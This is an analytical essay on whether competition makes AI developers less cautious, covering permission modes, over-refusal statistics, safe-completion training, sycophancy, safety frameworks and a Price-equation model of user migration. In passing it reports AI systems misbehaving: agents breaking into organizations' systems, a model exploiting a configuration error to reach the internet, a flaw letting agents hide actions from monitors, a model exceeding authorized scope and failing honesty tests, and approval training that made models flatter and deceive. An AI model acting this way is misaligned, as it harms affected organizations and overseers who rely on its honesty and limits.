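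Changes in market share don't obviously track how much autonomy a product allows. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says that agents working on their own in the cloud create 35% of the code changes it merges. Yet JetBrains (2026) found that the share of developers using Cursor fell from 18% in January to 12% in May–July 2026. Prices, model quality and many other things also changed, so these figures can't isolate the effect of permissions. Users also have little reason to leave a product over its permission prompts when they can switch most of them off.

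Tedium is the best-supported explanation for why people approve individual prompts without reading them. Trust probably matters more when users let an agent work alone for long periods, since experienced users still step in. The evidence that competition drives users' choices is much weaker.

### After the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, the public learned that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. Both companies paused some of their own work afterwards, but neither responded by making its products ask customers for approval more often.

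Anthropic did the opposite. It had introduced auto mode as a preview in March, when its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the existing prompts as "purposefully conservative". On 7 August, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on three subscription plans. By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The incidents didn't prompt the change, which Anthropic had been testing for months, but Anthropic went ahead despite them.

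Whether the new default, auto mode, is more permissive depends on what a user did before. Someone who read every prompt carefully now has less control. But a quarter of interactive sessions in June started in bypass mode, and auto mode adds a check for people who worked that way. Auto mode also ignores rules that allow almost any command, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders.

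Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier projects, so the mode may not explain the whole gap.

According to OpenAI's September 2026 documentation, all users can still choose to have the agent ask for approval, while desktop app users must change their settings before they can use automated review or full access. This is more cautious than Anthropic's default, but Codex already asked for approval by default in April, so these settings are not evidence of a change after July.

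Public data can't show whether users themselves became more careful. Anthropic's figures on bypass mode and permission rules date from June, before the incidents became known. At that time, the share of users with a rule allowing some commands automatically was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The incidents happened in the companies' own tests, so a programmer whose agent had never caused trouble had little reason to turn permission prompts back on.

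## Why developers loosen and tighten their rules

The argument from the assistant market works only if developers loosen their rules because cautious assistants lose users. Its proponents often point out that newer assistants refuse fewer requests, but this supports the competitiveness objection only if refusals fell because developers accepted more risk. Refusals can also fall because assistants have become better at recognizing which requests are harmful.

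### How refusals can fall without more risk

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. Its filter stops nine of the 10 and also refuses 50 harmless requests. The developer could make the filter less sensitive or build a more accurate one:

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Looser threshold | 7 | 20 | 27 |
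| Better filter | 9 | 10 | 19 |

With the looser threshold, three harmful requests get through instead of one. The better filter lets through no more harmful requests than the old one but refuses the fewest requests overall, so someone who counted only refusals would conclude that it was the most permissive of the three.

OpenAI seems to have built a better filter of this kind for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

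Text is harder, because the same question can come from a student or a criminal. OpenAI trained its older models to judge the request and either answer fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong. When they asked o3, one of those models, how to ignite a fireworks material from a distance, it gave detailed instructions if the question sounded like a technical exercise, but refused if they asked for the same information more bluntly.

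OpenAI trained GPT-5 to consider the safety of its answer instead. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt received a helpfulness score, *h*, and a safety score, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward was *h* × *s*.

In an invented example, detailed instructions score 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for the same reward. A general explanation without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model would learn to give that kind of answer. OpenAI calls such answers "safe completions". When the researchers put the technical-sounding fireworks question to GPT-5, it declined to give the specifications, explained why and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. In this case, the new method was stricter than the old one. GPT-5 also said what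 it was withholding, whereas the partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested were vague.

Under this formula, a less safe answer can still score higher if it is more helpful. If the grader considered the detailed instructions a minor violation and gave them 0.7 for safety, their overall score would be 0.7, higher than the general explanation's. How cautious the model becomes depends partly on how harshly OpenAI scores small violations.

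Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on prompts whose purpose was unclear and by 10 points on malicious prompts. Because GPT-5 is also more capable in other ways, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. The new method made answers to unclear prompts safer and had little effect on safety elsewhere, apart from a slight decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

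The new method also made answers more helpful. The smaller model gained the most on malicious prompts, where its score rose by over one point on a four-point scale. But a flat refusal automatically gets the lowest score, so a model can gain a point by adding safety advice to a refusal. That may help users, but the higher score doesn't mean they got what they asked for.

OpenAI also loosened its policy on illegal activity when it introduced the method. Its models previously had to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Now they may answer unless the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so GPT-5 can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. A grader applying the new policy would accept some answers that the old one prohibited, which alone could raise measured safety.

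Human reviewers provided a check on this by rating answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old method's. They found the new answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, but the results suggest that better technique explains at least part of the improvement.

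Researchers outside the large AI companies also work on over-refusal, although they have no chatbot subscribers to lose. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) rewarded a small open model for exploring harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. They report that the model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size.

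### Changes to content rules

OpenAI's best-known loosening of its rules was its February 2025 revision of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the changes support people's freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* says the new version explicitly allowed discussion of controversial topics.

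Politics may have influenced the timing of OpenAI's February revision. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that it came shortly after the US presidency changed hands. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that the federal government would buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", a policy widely known as the "woke AI" order. The order came five months too late to explain the revision, although OpenAI may have anticipated what the new administration wanted. It also concerns political slant more than caution. A model could comply by presenting several views on immigration and still refuse to explain how to build a weapon.

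Competition is also a plausible motive, since the Model Spec predicts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will do worse in an open market. OpenAI may have feared losing users to more permissive rivals, although it was not visibly losing them in 2025, when ChatGPT's audience was growing quickly.

Later revisions mostly added caution. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists four between September 2025 and August 2026:

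| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Agents should stay within an agreed scope and prefer reversible actions. Safe completions become the standard way to decline. |
| October 2025 | Models should respond carefully to signs of delusion or mania and discourage emotional reliance on the assistant. |
| December 2025 | Models should follow stricter rules with users aged 13 to 17. |
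| August 2026 | Models should follow clearer rules about relationships with teenagers and be open about their own limits. |

The September rules for agents come closer to describing a value-conservative AI than any rule about controversial topics does, because they limit the model to actions the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The February revision alone does not show that OpenAI was allowing more speech while asking for more restraint in action.

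A model may not follow its written rules, so Dai and colleagues measured refusals directly. Every two weeks, they asked several models to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time, and GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Wikipedia text is rarely dangerous, so most of these refusals were probably over-refusals. The decline therefore looks more like an improvement in recognizing harmless requests than a greater willingness to answer harmful ones, although the test could not confirm this because it did not include harmful requests.

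Refusals on some topics increased without an announcement from OpenAI. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill that would let people sue those who mail abortion drugs. Dai and colleagues suggest that current events may have influenced both changes, but their only evidence is the timing. Neither change would be expected if OpenAI were steadily giving way to users who dislike refusals.

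In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which complied fully or partly 21% of the time. The rate ranged from 8% for a small Llama model to 38% for a version of Qwen3-32B. Both are open-weight, so caution varies widely even among open-weight models. The study does not measure over-refusal, and its overall compliance rates do not show whether the industry has become looser over time.

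Li and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic have largely stopped apologizing when they refuse requests. Models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Most refusals across the 16 models gave ethical reasons, often criticizing the request. If developers were shaping refusals mainly to please the users being refused, they would probably have made the refusals more polite.

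Anthropic has also tried to reduce over-refusal. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said the model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. In the earlier example, that would reduce the 50 mistaken refusals to about 27. The figure does not measure how many harmful requests the model stopped, so by itself it is consistent with either a looser threshold or a better filter. But Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of how it trained the model, favoring answers that both followed the policy and helped the user more, so better technique is probably part of the explanation.

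Anthropic has commercial reasons to avoid over-refusal, and its constitution also gives an ethical one, which is that refusing a harmless request leaves someone without help. Either kind of reason would probably lead Anthropic to want fewer mistaken refusals, so its statements cannot show which mattered more.

xAI has used looser rules most openly to attract users. When it introduced Grok in November 2023, it advertised that Grok would answer questions that most other AI systems rejected. xAI evidently believed that some people wanted a more permissive assistant. But it was also a newcomer competing with ChatGPT, and permissiveness was one way to stand out. A small company can profit from users the market leader turns away without forcing the leader to copy it. Its approach was costly too, since Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over sexualized images.

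### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He defended the plan against critics by saying that policing morality was not the company's job (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Fortune (2025) quoted a commentator who saw the plan as a sign that OpenAI was behaving partly like a social media company. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that it would backfire because parents would not trust the age checks.

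OpenAI first planned to release the feature in December 2025, then in early 2026. In March 2026, it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which retells reporting by the Financial Times, gives several reasons:

- Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers found difficult to filter out.
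- The system for predicting users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.
- Advisers warned that explicit chats could create unhealthy attachments and endanger people's mental health.
- Some staff thought the feature did not fit OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors thought the feature would bring in too little money to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI explained that it was concentrating on other products. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company also wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

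The first two reasons are technical failures. A developer that cannot separate acceptable requests from unacceptable ones may have to refuse both. OpenAI, for example, wanted a filter that would allow legal erotica, block illegal material and keep minors out, but it could not build one accurate enough. If a million minors used ChatGPT and the age system misclassified a tenth of them as adults, about 100,000 could reach explicit conversations.

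The investors' opposition is a bigger problem for the competitiveness objection. Grok was already more permissive, and many companion apps sold sexual conversation, so OpenAI could expect some demand. Yet the investors, who wanted OpenAI to make money, opposed the feature. They may have been wrong about its value, but their reaction shows that commercial pressure can favor a stricter product when the extra revenue is small and the possible scandal is large.

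### Training on user approval

Users' tastes can also change a model without anyone deciding to change its rules. Companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, compare how people respond to different versions, and train models to produce the replies people prefer. Someone who describes a reckless business plan may rate a reply that calls it brilliant higher than one that points out its flaws.

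On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. It withdrew the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable, or sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

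A small change in training can cause such a shift. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main training signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.64 to 0.56, but if they make up 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.62 to 0.58. The company's written rules could prohibit flattery in both cases.

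The episode supports one part of the competitiveness objection, because trying to please users made a model worse in a way OpenAI had not intended. But public criticism helped push OpenAI to reverse the change within days. People liked individual replies more but still objected to an assistant that flattered everyone. A developer that responds only to ratings of individual replies will miss that objection until after release.

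OpenAI's release notes contain less prominent examples. In August 2024, it released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, though it said it could not specify exactly how the replies differed. In January 2026, it reduced how long one model thought before answering because users preferred faster responses. In March 2026, it removed "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats in response to user feedback. This is the most direct evidence here that annoyance with caution can change a product, but OpenAI's announcement does not show how many of the removed caveats were useful.

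El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of competition more directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained language models to win over audiences, simulated by another language model, when selling products, running for election and posting on social media. Sales rose by 6.3%, while deceptive marketing rose by 14%. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

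The increases are relative to the untrained models, so if disinformation was rare at the start, it could still be fairly rare after even the largest increase. Real audiences may also punish deception more than a simulated one, especially when they can remember who misled them. The experiment shows that training a model to win approval can make it less honest without anyone choosing that outcome. Such training would not necessarily stop a model from asking before it acts, since asking good questions might win more approval.

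### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out when they will add protections, delay a release or stop training a more powerful model. These frameworks bear more directly on the competitiveness objection than content rules do. A company that pauses training could fall behind in the abilities that matter most, while one that lets its chatbot write darker fiction can change its mind later and lose little time.

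Some of these frameworks explicitly allow a developer to relax its rules if its rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic included a similar exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It reasoned that if a rival had already created the danger, lowering its own safeguards would add little to it.

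Each company may be right that its own contribution to the risk is small. But if five companies reason this way after a sixth releases a dangerous model, the world will have six such models instead of one, and people will have more opportunities to steal or misuse them. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. In its earlier policy, it had promised to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

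Under such a rule, a close race can keep every developer from pausing. If two developers are a month apart and each would pause only with a six-month lead, neither will pause, even if both believe their next model is unsafe. Both might prefer a joint pause, but neither could arrange one alone.

This is the strongest evidence that competition makes developers less cautious, because Anthropic had made a specific promise and weakened it, citing its rivals. But Anthropic was worried that other developers would build more capable systems first, which could happen even if every chatbot user preferred Claude. The pressure did not come from users who were tired of refusals. Customers cannot see whether a company would have paused, and few choose an assistant by reading its safety framework.

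Anthropic gave up this promise in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon, in which it kept its limits and lost a large customer as a result. A company can therefore respond to competition in one area without becoming less cautious in all the others.

### The restrictions and pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, OpenAI tightened its rules in ways that did slow it down. One restriction concerned cybersecurity, where the same skill can help someone repair a system or break into it. OpenAI's *Changelog* announced on 7 August that approved defenders could choose between two levels of access to its security models. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model.

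Identity checks give a developer information that a customer's request does not contain. A defender and a criminal might type the same question about a software flaw, and a filter that reads only the question could not tell them apart. If the checks are reliable, the developer can be both stricter with the public and more useful to professionals. Security testers would then have less reason to switch to uncensored models, unless they could not get approval.

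In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of its work. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after cutting off internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September incident to the 2nd, while other reports date it to the 20th, so the second pause lasted at most about four weeks, and perhaps less than two.

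The improvements are also hard for outsiders to judge. The safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

Canceling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the more expensive decision. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. The model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorized, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

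Staying within an authorized scope is much of what a value-conservative AI would do, so this is a case of OpenAI withholding a finished model because it lacked a form of caution. But the decision may also have been good business, because a company that gives an agent access to its files and accounts does not want it to do things nobody authorized. Customers and safety researchers both want caution when it makes a product more reliable.

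In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, and that this slows its releases. That contradicts the simplest version of the competitiveness objection, in which a leading developer can never risk slowing down. The evidence is still limited, because OpenAI acted after embarrassing incidents involving its own systems, and customers could keep using the original Astra while they waited. A delay of weeks is also weak evidence about whether the company would accept being years behind.

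### How lawsuits and large customers encourage caution

A lawsuit can make one harmful answer far more expensive than many refusals. A developer that cared only about money would refuse a request whenever the probability of a successful claim, multiplied by the cost of that claim, was greater than the business lost by refusing. If a refusal loses 5 cents of business and a successful claim costs $10 million, refusing saves money when the probability of such a claim is above one in 200 million. Companies can't estimate such small probabilities for individual requests, so they may restrict a whole subject or group of users instead.

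In October 2026, attorneys general from eight US states sued OpenAI. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect children. They want penalties, damages, changes to the product and any profits made from young users who were harmed. No court has established the allegations. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) notes that the cases followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, which shows how expensive such claims can become.

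The states criticize ChatGPT for being agreeable and engaging, which they argue leads people to trust it when it reinforces delusions or gives dangerous medical advice. Training on user approval encourages the same qualities, so a developer could face legal costs for behavior that users rated highly. The states also want to stop OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. If a court agreed, which is far from certain, the law would restrict a developer's research as well as its chatbot.

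On 18 August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on material about self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex. The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*, which retells a Financial Times report, says the company was then defending several lawsuits from families and preparing for a possible stock market listing. Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on teenagers and families, said the company had not seen a problem with excessive use but had chosen a conservative approach because there was too little research. She also said about 90% of teenagers use ChatGPT for studying, so most of them may rarely notice the limits.

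Announcing stricter rules is easier than making them work. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that the promised protections were not working properly. Legal pressure gives a company reason to appear careful, and outside tests are needed to show whether the product has changed.

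Large business customers also influence how strict developers make their rules. A retailer that puts an AI model in its customer service chat is responsible for what customers read there, and one offensive reply could cost it more than the subscription. According to The Next Web, an association with explicit content looked too risky for OpenAI partly because the company was trying to win business customers. But a retailer, like the bank in the earlier example, would not want the model to refuse harmless questions.

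Governments that buy AI can push developers to loosen or tighten their rules. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits than Anthropic would accept, while the order on "woke AI" required a particular kind of neutrality. Other governments require more restrictions. Dai and colleagues cite Chinese rules under which generated content must reflect "core socialist values", and they found that DeepSeek's models often refused to write about subjects sensitive in China, while OpenAI's did not. A developer that sells in several countries may therefore become stricter on one subject and looser on another in the same year, even if its users' tastes have not changed.

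## Measuring selection pressure from user movement and policy change

Assistants might become more permissive on average over a year because users moved to permissive providers, or because providers loosened their rules for existing users. People who cite user migration as evidence for the competitiveness objection usually mean the first, but the average alone cannot show which happened. Biologists face the same problem when a trait becomes more common in a population, and economists have borrowed their methods to study firms.

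### When growth counts as selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. For AI assistants, the conditions are that providers differ in permissiveness, that these differences affect how fast the providers grow, and that the differences either last from one version to the next or spread because rivals copy them.

The comparison of 16 models by Li, Wang and colleagues showed that providers differ, but it is less certain whether the differences last. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts, five times each. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompt changed in the other direction. If a provider attracts users with a permissive model and replaces it with a strict one six months later, those users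 no longer make the market more permissive.

The second condition, that permissiveness affects growth, is the disputed one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI agents in general meet Lewontin's conditions, and it lists accuracy, low cost and self-preservation among the traits that help an AI replace its rivals. Even if that is right, an assistant that spreads because of its low cost is not evidence that permissiveness affects growth.

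### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived an equation that splits the change in a population's average into two parts. For assistants, it can be written as:

Change in mean permissiveness = Cov(w, p) / W + E(w × Δp) / W

Here *p* is a provider's permissiveness at the start, and Δp is how much the provider changes it. The growth factor *w* is the provider's number of users at the end divided by its number at the start, and *W* is the average of *w* across providers. All averages weight each provider by its starting share of users.

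Cov(w, p) is the covariance of growth and permissiveness, which is positive when permissive providers tend to grow faster than the rest. Dividing it by *W* gives the movement term, the change from users ending up with different providers. The other part, the policy term, is the change from providers altering their own systems. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the same split more memorably as the change in shares times the old values, plus the new shares times the change in values.

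Suppose that three providers start with these invented figures:

| Provider | Starting share | Permissiveness | Growth factor | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 47.4% |
| B | 30% | 0.70 | 1.05 | 29.9% |
| C | 20% | 0.95 | 1.20 | 22.7% |

Mean permissiveness starts at 0.70, and *W* is 1.055. The covariance is the average of *w* × *p* (0.7485) minus 1.055 × 0.70 (0.7385), which equals 0.0100. Dividing by 1.055 gives 0.00948, so the movement of users makes the market about 0.9 percentage points more permissive.

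If provider A also raises its permissiveness from 0.60 to 0.70, the policy term is 0.5 × 1.00 × 0.10 / 1.055, or 4.7 points, which is five times as large as the movement term. The policy term is larger because A's decision affects nearly half of all users at once, while C's faster growth changed its share by less than three points. For movement alone to add 4.7 points, C would have had to more than double its users. If A had instead tightened its rules by only two points, to 0.58, the change would have cancelled the effect of the movement.

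Policy changes may well matter more than migration among business customers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites industry figures in which 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Most of the teams that upgraded got the new model's rules without having sought them.

The policy term also includes changes unrelated to competition. A developer may build a more accurate filter, respond to a lawsuit or copy a successful rival, and only the copying would count as selection pressure. A small movement term does not prove that the pressure is weak. If A loosened its rules as soon as C appeared, because it feared losing users, perhaps nobody would move, and all of the pressure's effect would then show up in the policy term.

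Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is true by definition and is not a prediction. It can describe last year's change exactly, but the covariance may be different next year. He also explains that anyone using it has to choose the units. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it said refused fewer harmless requests, many customers switched to it from Claude 3.5. This counts as movement to a more permissive assistant if the units are models, but as a policy change by Anthropic, with no movement, if the units are providers. Providers are the better choice for the competitiveness objection, which is about whether a careful developer loses out to a less careful one.

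Economists have used the Price equation in much the same way. *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* (2004) splits change within an industry into a selection effect, from some firms outgrowing others, and an "innovation effect", from firms changing themselves. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation in productivity growth*, uses the equation to correct a bias in how economists divide productivity growth between those two sources.

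### Trying it on real figures

Nobody has published all the numbers needed to calculate the movement term for real assistants, but market share estimates allow a partial calculation. Fortune (2026) reports estimates by the analytics company Apptopia that Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later. If Grok were 20 points more permissive than its rivals, and the rivals were all equally permissive, Grok's growth would have made the market 2.7 points more permissive.

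Website visits give a much smaller number. Grok had 3.5% of them in mid-January 2026, according to Similarweb data reported by PPC Land (2026). Even if it had started 2025 with none, its growth would have added at most 0.7 points under the same assumptions. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), from the marketing agency Momentic, estimates that Grok had 1.9% of visits to the seven largest chatbots by October 2026.

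Claude's growth probably made the average less permissive. Its share of web traffic rose from 1.6% to 8.9% in the year to May 2026, according to later Similarweb data reported by PPC Land (2026). If Claude were 10 points more cautious than its rivals, that growth would have lowered the market's permissiveness by about 0.7 points, as much as Grok's web visits could have raised it in 2025. The shift was larger among business customers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The movement term for that market could easily be negative.

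The 20-point and 10-point gaps are guesses, because researchers have not measured the permissiveness of all these products with one test. Whether a provider's models appear to become stricter or more permissive can also depend on the test. Opus became stricter on the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, but it used different prompts and compared different versions.

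A raw refusal rate is also a poor measure of *p* because it includes mistaken refusals. *RefusalBench* found that the extra prompts Opus 4.7 refused were legitimate research prompts and that the model became no better at detecting harmful ones.

### Permissiveness or price?

A positive movement term shows only that permissive providers grew faster. They may have done so because they were cheaper, quicker or better at coding. In the next table, permissiveness slows a provider's growth, yet the movement term is positive. Each provider starts with a quarter of the market.

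| Provider | Permissiveness | Monthly price | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60 | $20 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.60 | $10 | 1.20 |
| F | 0.90 | $10 | 1.16 |
| G | 0.90 | $10 | 1.16 |

The two permissive providers grew by 16% and the two cautious ones by 10% on average, so the market became 0.4 points more permissive. But among the three providers that charge $10, the cautious one grew fastest. The cautious group did worse overall only because it included the expensive provider D.

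In 1983, the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for making this kind of comparison when there are many traits and no neat matches. It uses a regression to estimate how much each trait changes relative growth, *w*/*W*, while the other measured traits stay the same. They called the result for each trait its selection gradient, β. With permissiveness *p* and price *c*, the movement term becomes:

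Movement term = β_p × Var(p) + β_c × Cov(p, c)

Var(p), the variance of permissiveness, measures how much providers differ in it. In the example, β_p is −0.118 and Var(p) is 0.0225, so permissiveness itself lowers the market's average permissiveness by about 0.3 points. The gradient for price, β_c, is −0.0177 per dollar, and Cov(p, c) is −0.375 because the permissive providers are cheaper. Multiplying these gives a rise of about 0.7 points. An observer would see the net rise of 0.4 points.

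Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, brought selection gradients into evolutionary economics and used simulations to show how misleading an average can be. They gave each of 100 firms three characteristics, one that slowed growth and two that sped it up. When the characteristics were unrelated, the average level of the harmful one fell by 0.38 in a typical run. When the harmful one had a correlation of 0.95 with a helpful one, its average rose by 0.08 in one run, even though it slowed growth as much as before.

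The same problem can hide a real advantage of permissiveness. Uncensored models are mostly small, so they may lose users because they are weak and gain some because they are permissive. If weakness has the larger effect, user movement will make the market less permissive even though permissiveness attracts users. The sign of the movement term therefore can't confirm or refute the competitiveness objection.

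Price is a serious rival explanation because it varies widely. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years. When open models gained share on OpenRouter, they were also several times cheaper than closed models there.

Selection gradients account only for measured traits, and leaving out a related trait can distort them. For this reason, *Water availability as an agent of selection in introduced populations*, a study of flowering time in a small plant, included the number of branches in its regression. For assistants, the traits that are easy to leave out include brand and whether the assistant comes preinstalled on a phone. Traits that nearly always occur together also cause problems, as Chong, Fung and Stinchcombe (2018) explain in *A note on measuring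 natural selection on principal component scores*. If every permissive provider were cheap and every cautious one expensive, a regression could not separate the effect of price from that of permissiveness.

The assistant market also has too few large providers. A regression with seven providers and six traits will usually fit the data perfectly, whatever the numbers are, so the fit is not evidence. Luck also matters more in a small group. The Pentagon dispute brought Claude a burst of downloads in one weekend, and a single event like that could change the sign of the covariance for the year.

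Frank points out that splitting a change into parts only describes it. To say that permissiveness caused growth, a researcher also has to claim that a provider would have grown differently if it had changed only its permissiveness. Comparing providers rarely supports that claim because, as Kireyev notes, changing providers alters capability, style, speed and cost along with refusals.

### Displacement and coexistence

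The Price equation depends only on how fast providers grow relative to each other. In the first example, provider A's market share fell from 50% to 47.4% even though its number of users did not change (its growth factor was 1). If the market began with 100 million users, it ended with 105.5 million, and all of the additional users could have been new to AI assistants.

Something similar has happened to ChatGPT. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts its share of generative AI web traffic at around 53%, down from roughly 76% a year earlier. But total visits to generative AI sites grew by 70%, to 9.5 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026), which draws on the same report. If both figures cover the same sites and months, visits to ChatGPT grew by about 19% even though its share fell.

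The competitiveness objection predicts displacement, in which permissive systems keep growing until cautious ones have too few customers to continue. A falling share for cautious systems is also consistent with coexistence, in which a permissive provider attracts the people cautious providers turn away and then stops gaining share. Suppose that 10% of users often want things that cautious providers refuse, and a permissive newcomer with *p* at 0.95 wins all of them from rivals at 0.60. Mean permissiveness rises by 3.5 points and then stays there, because the newcomer has no advantage to offer the other 90%. While the newcomer is winning those users, the movement term would be positive under either displacement or coexistence.

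To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see whether a permissive provider's advantage shrinks as its share rises. If the provider outgrows cautious rivals as easily at 40% of the market as at 4%, displacement is the better explanation. Grok's share of web visits appears to have fallen during 2026, which does not fit steady displacement, although that measure excludes people who use Grok inside X.

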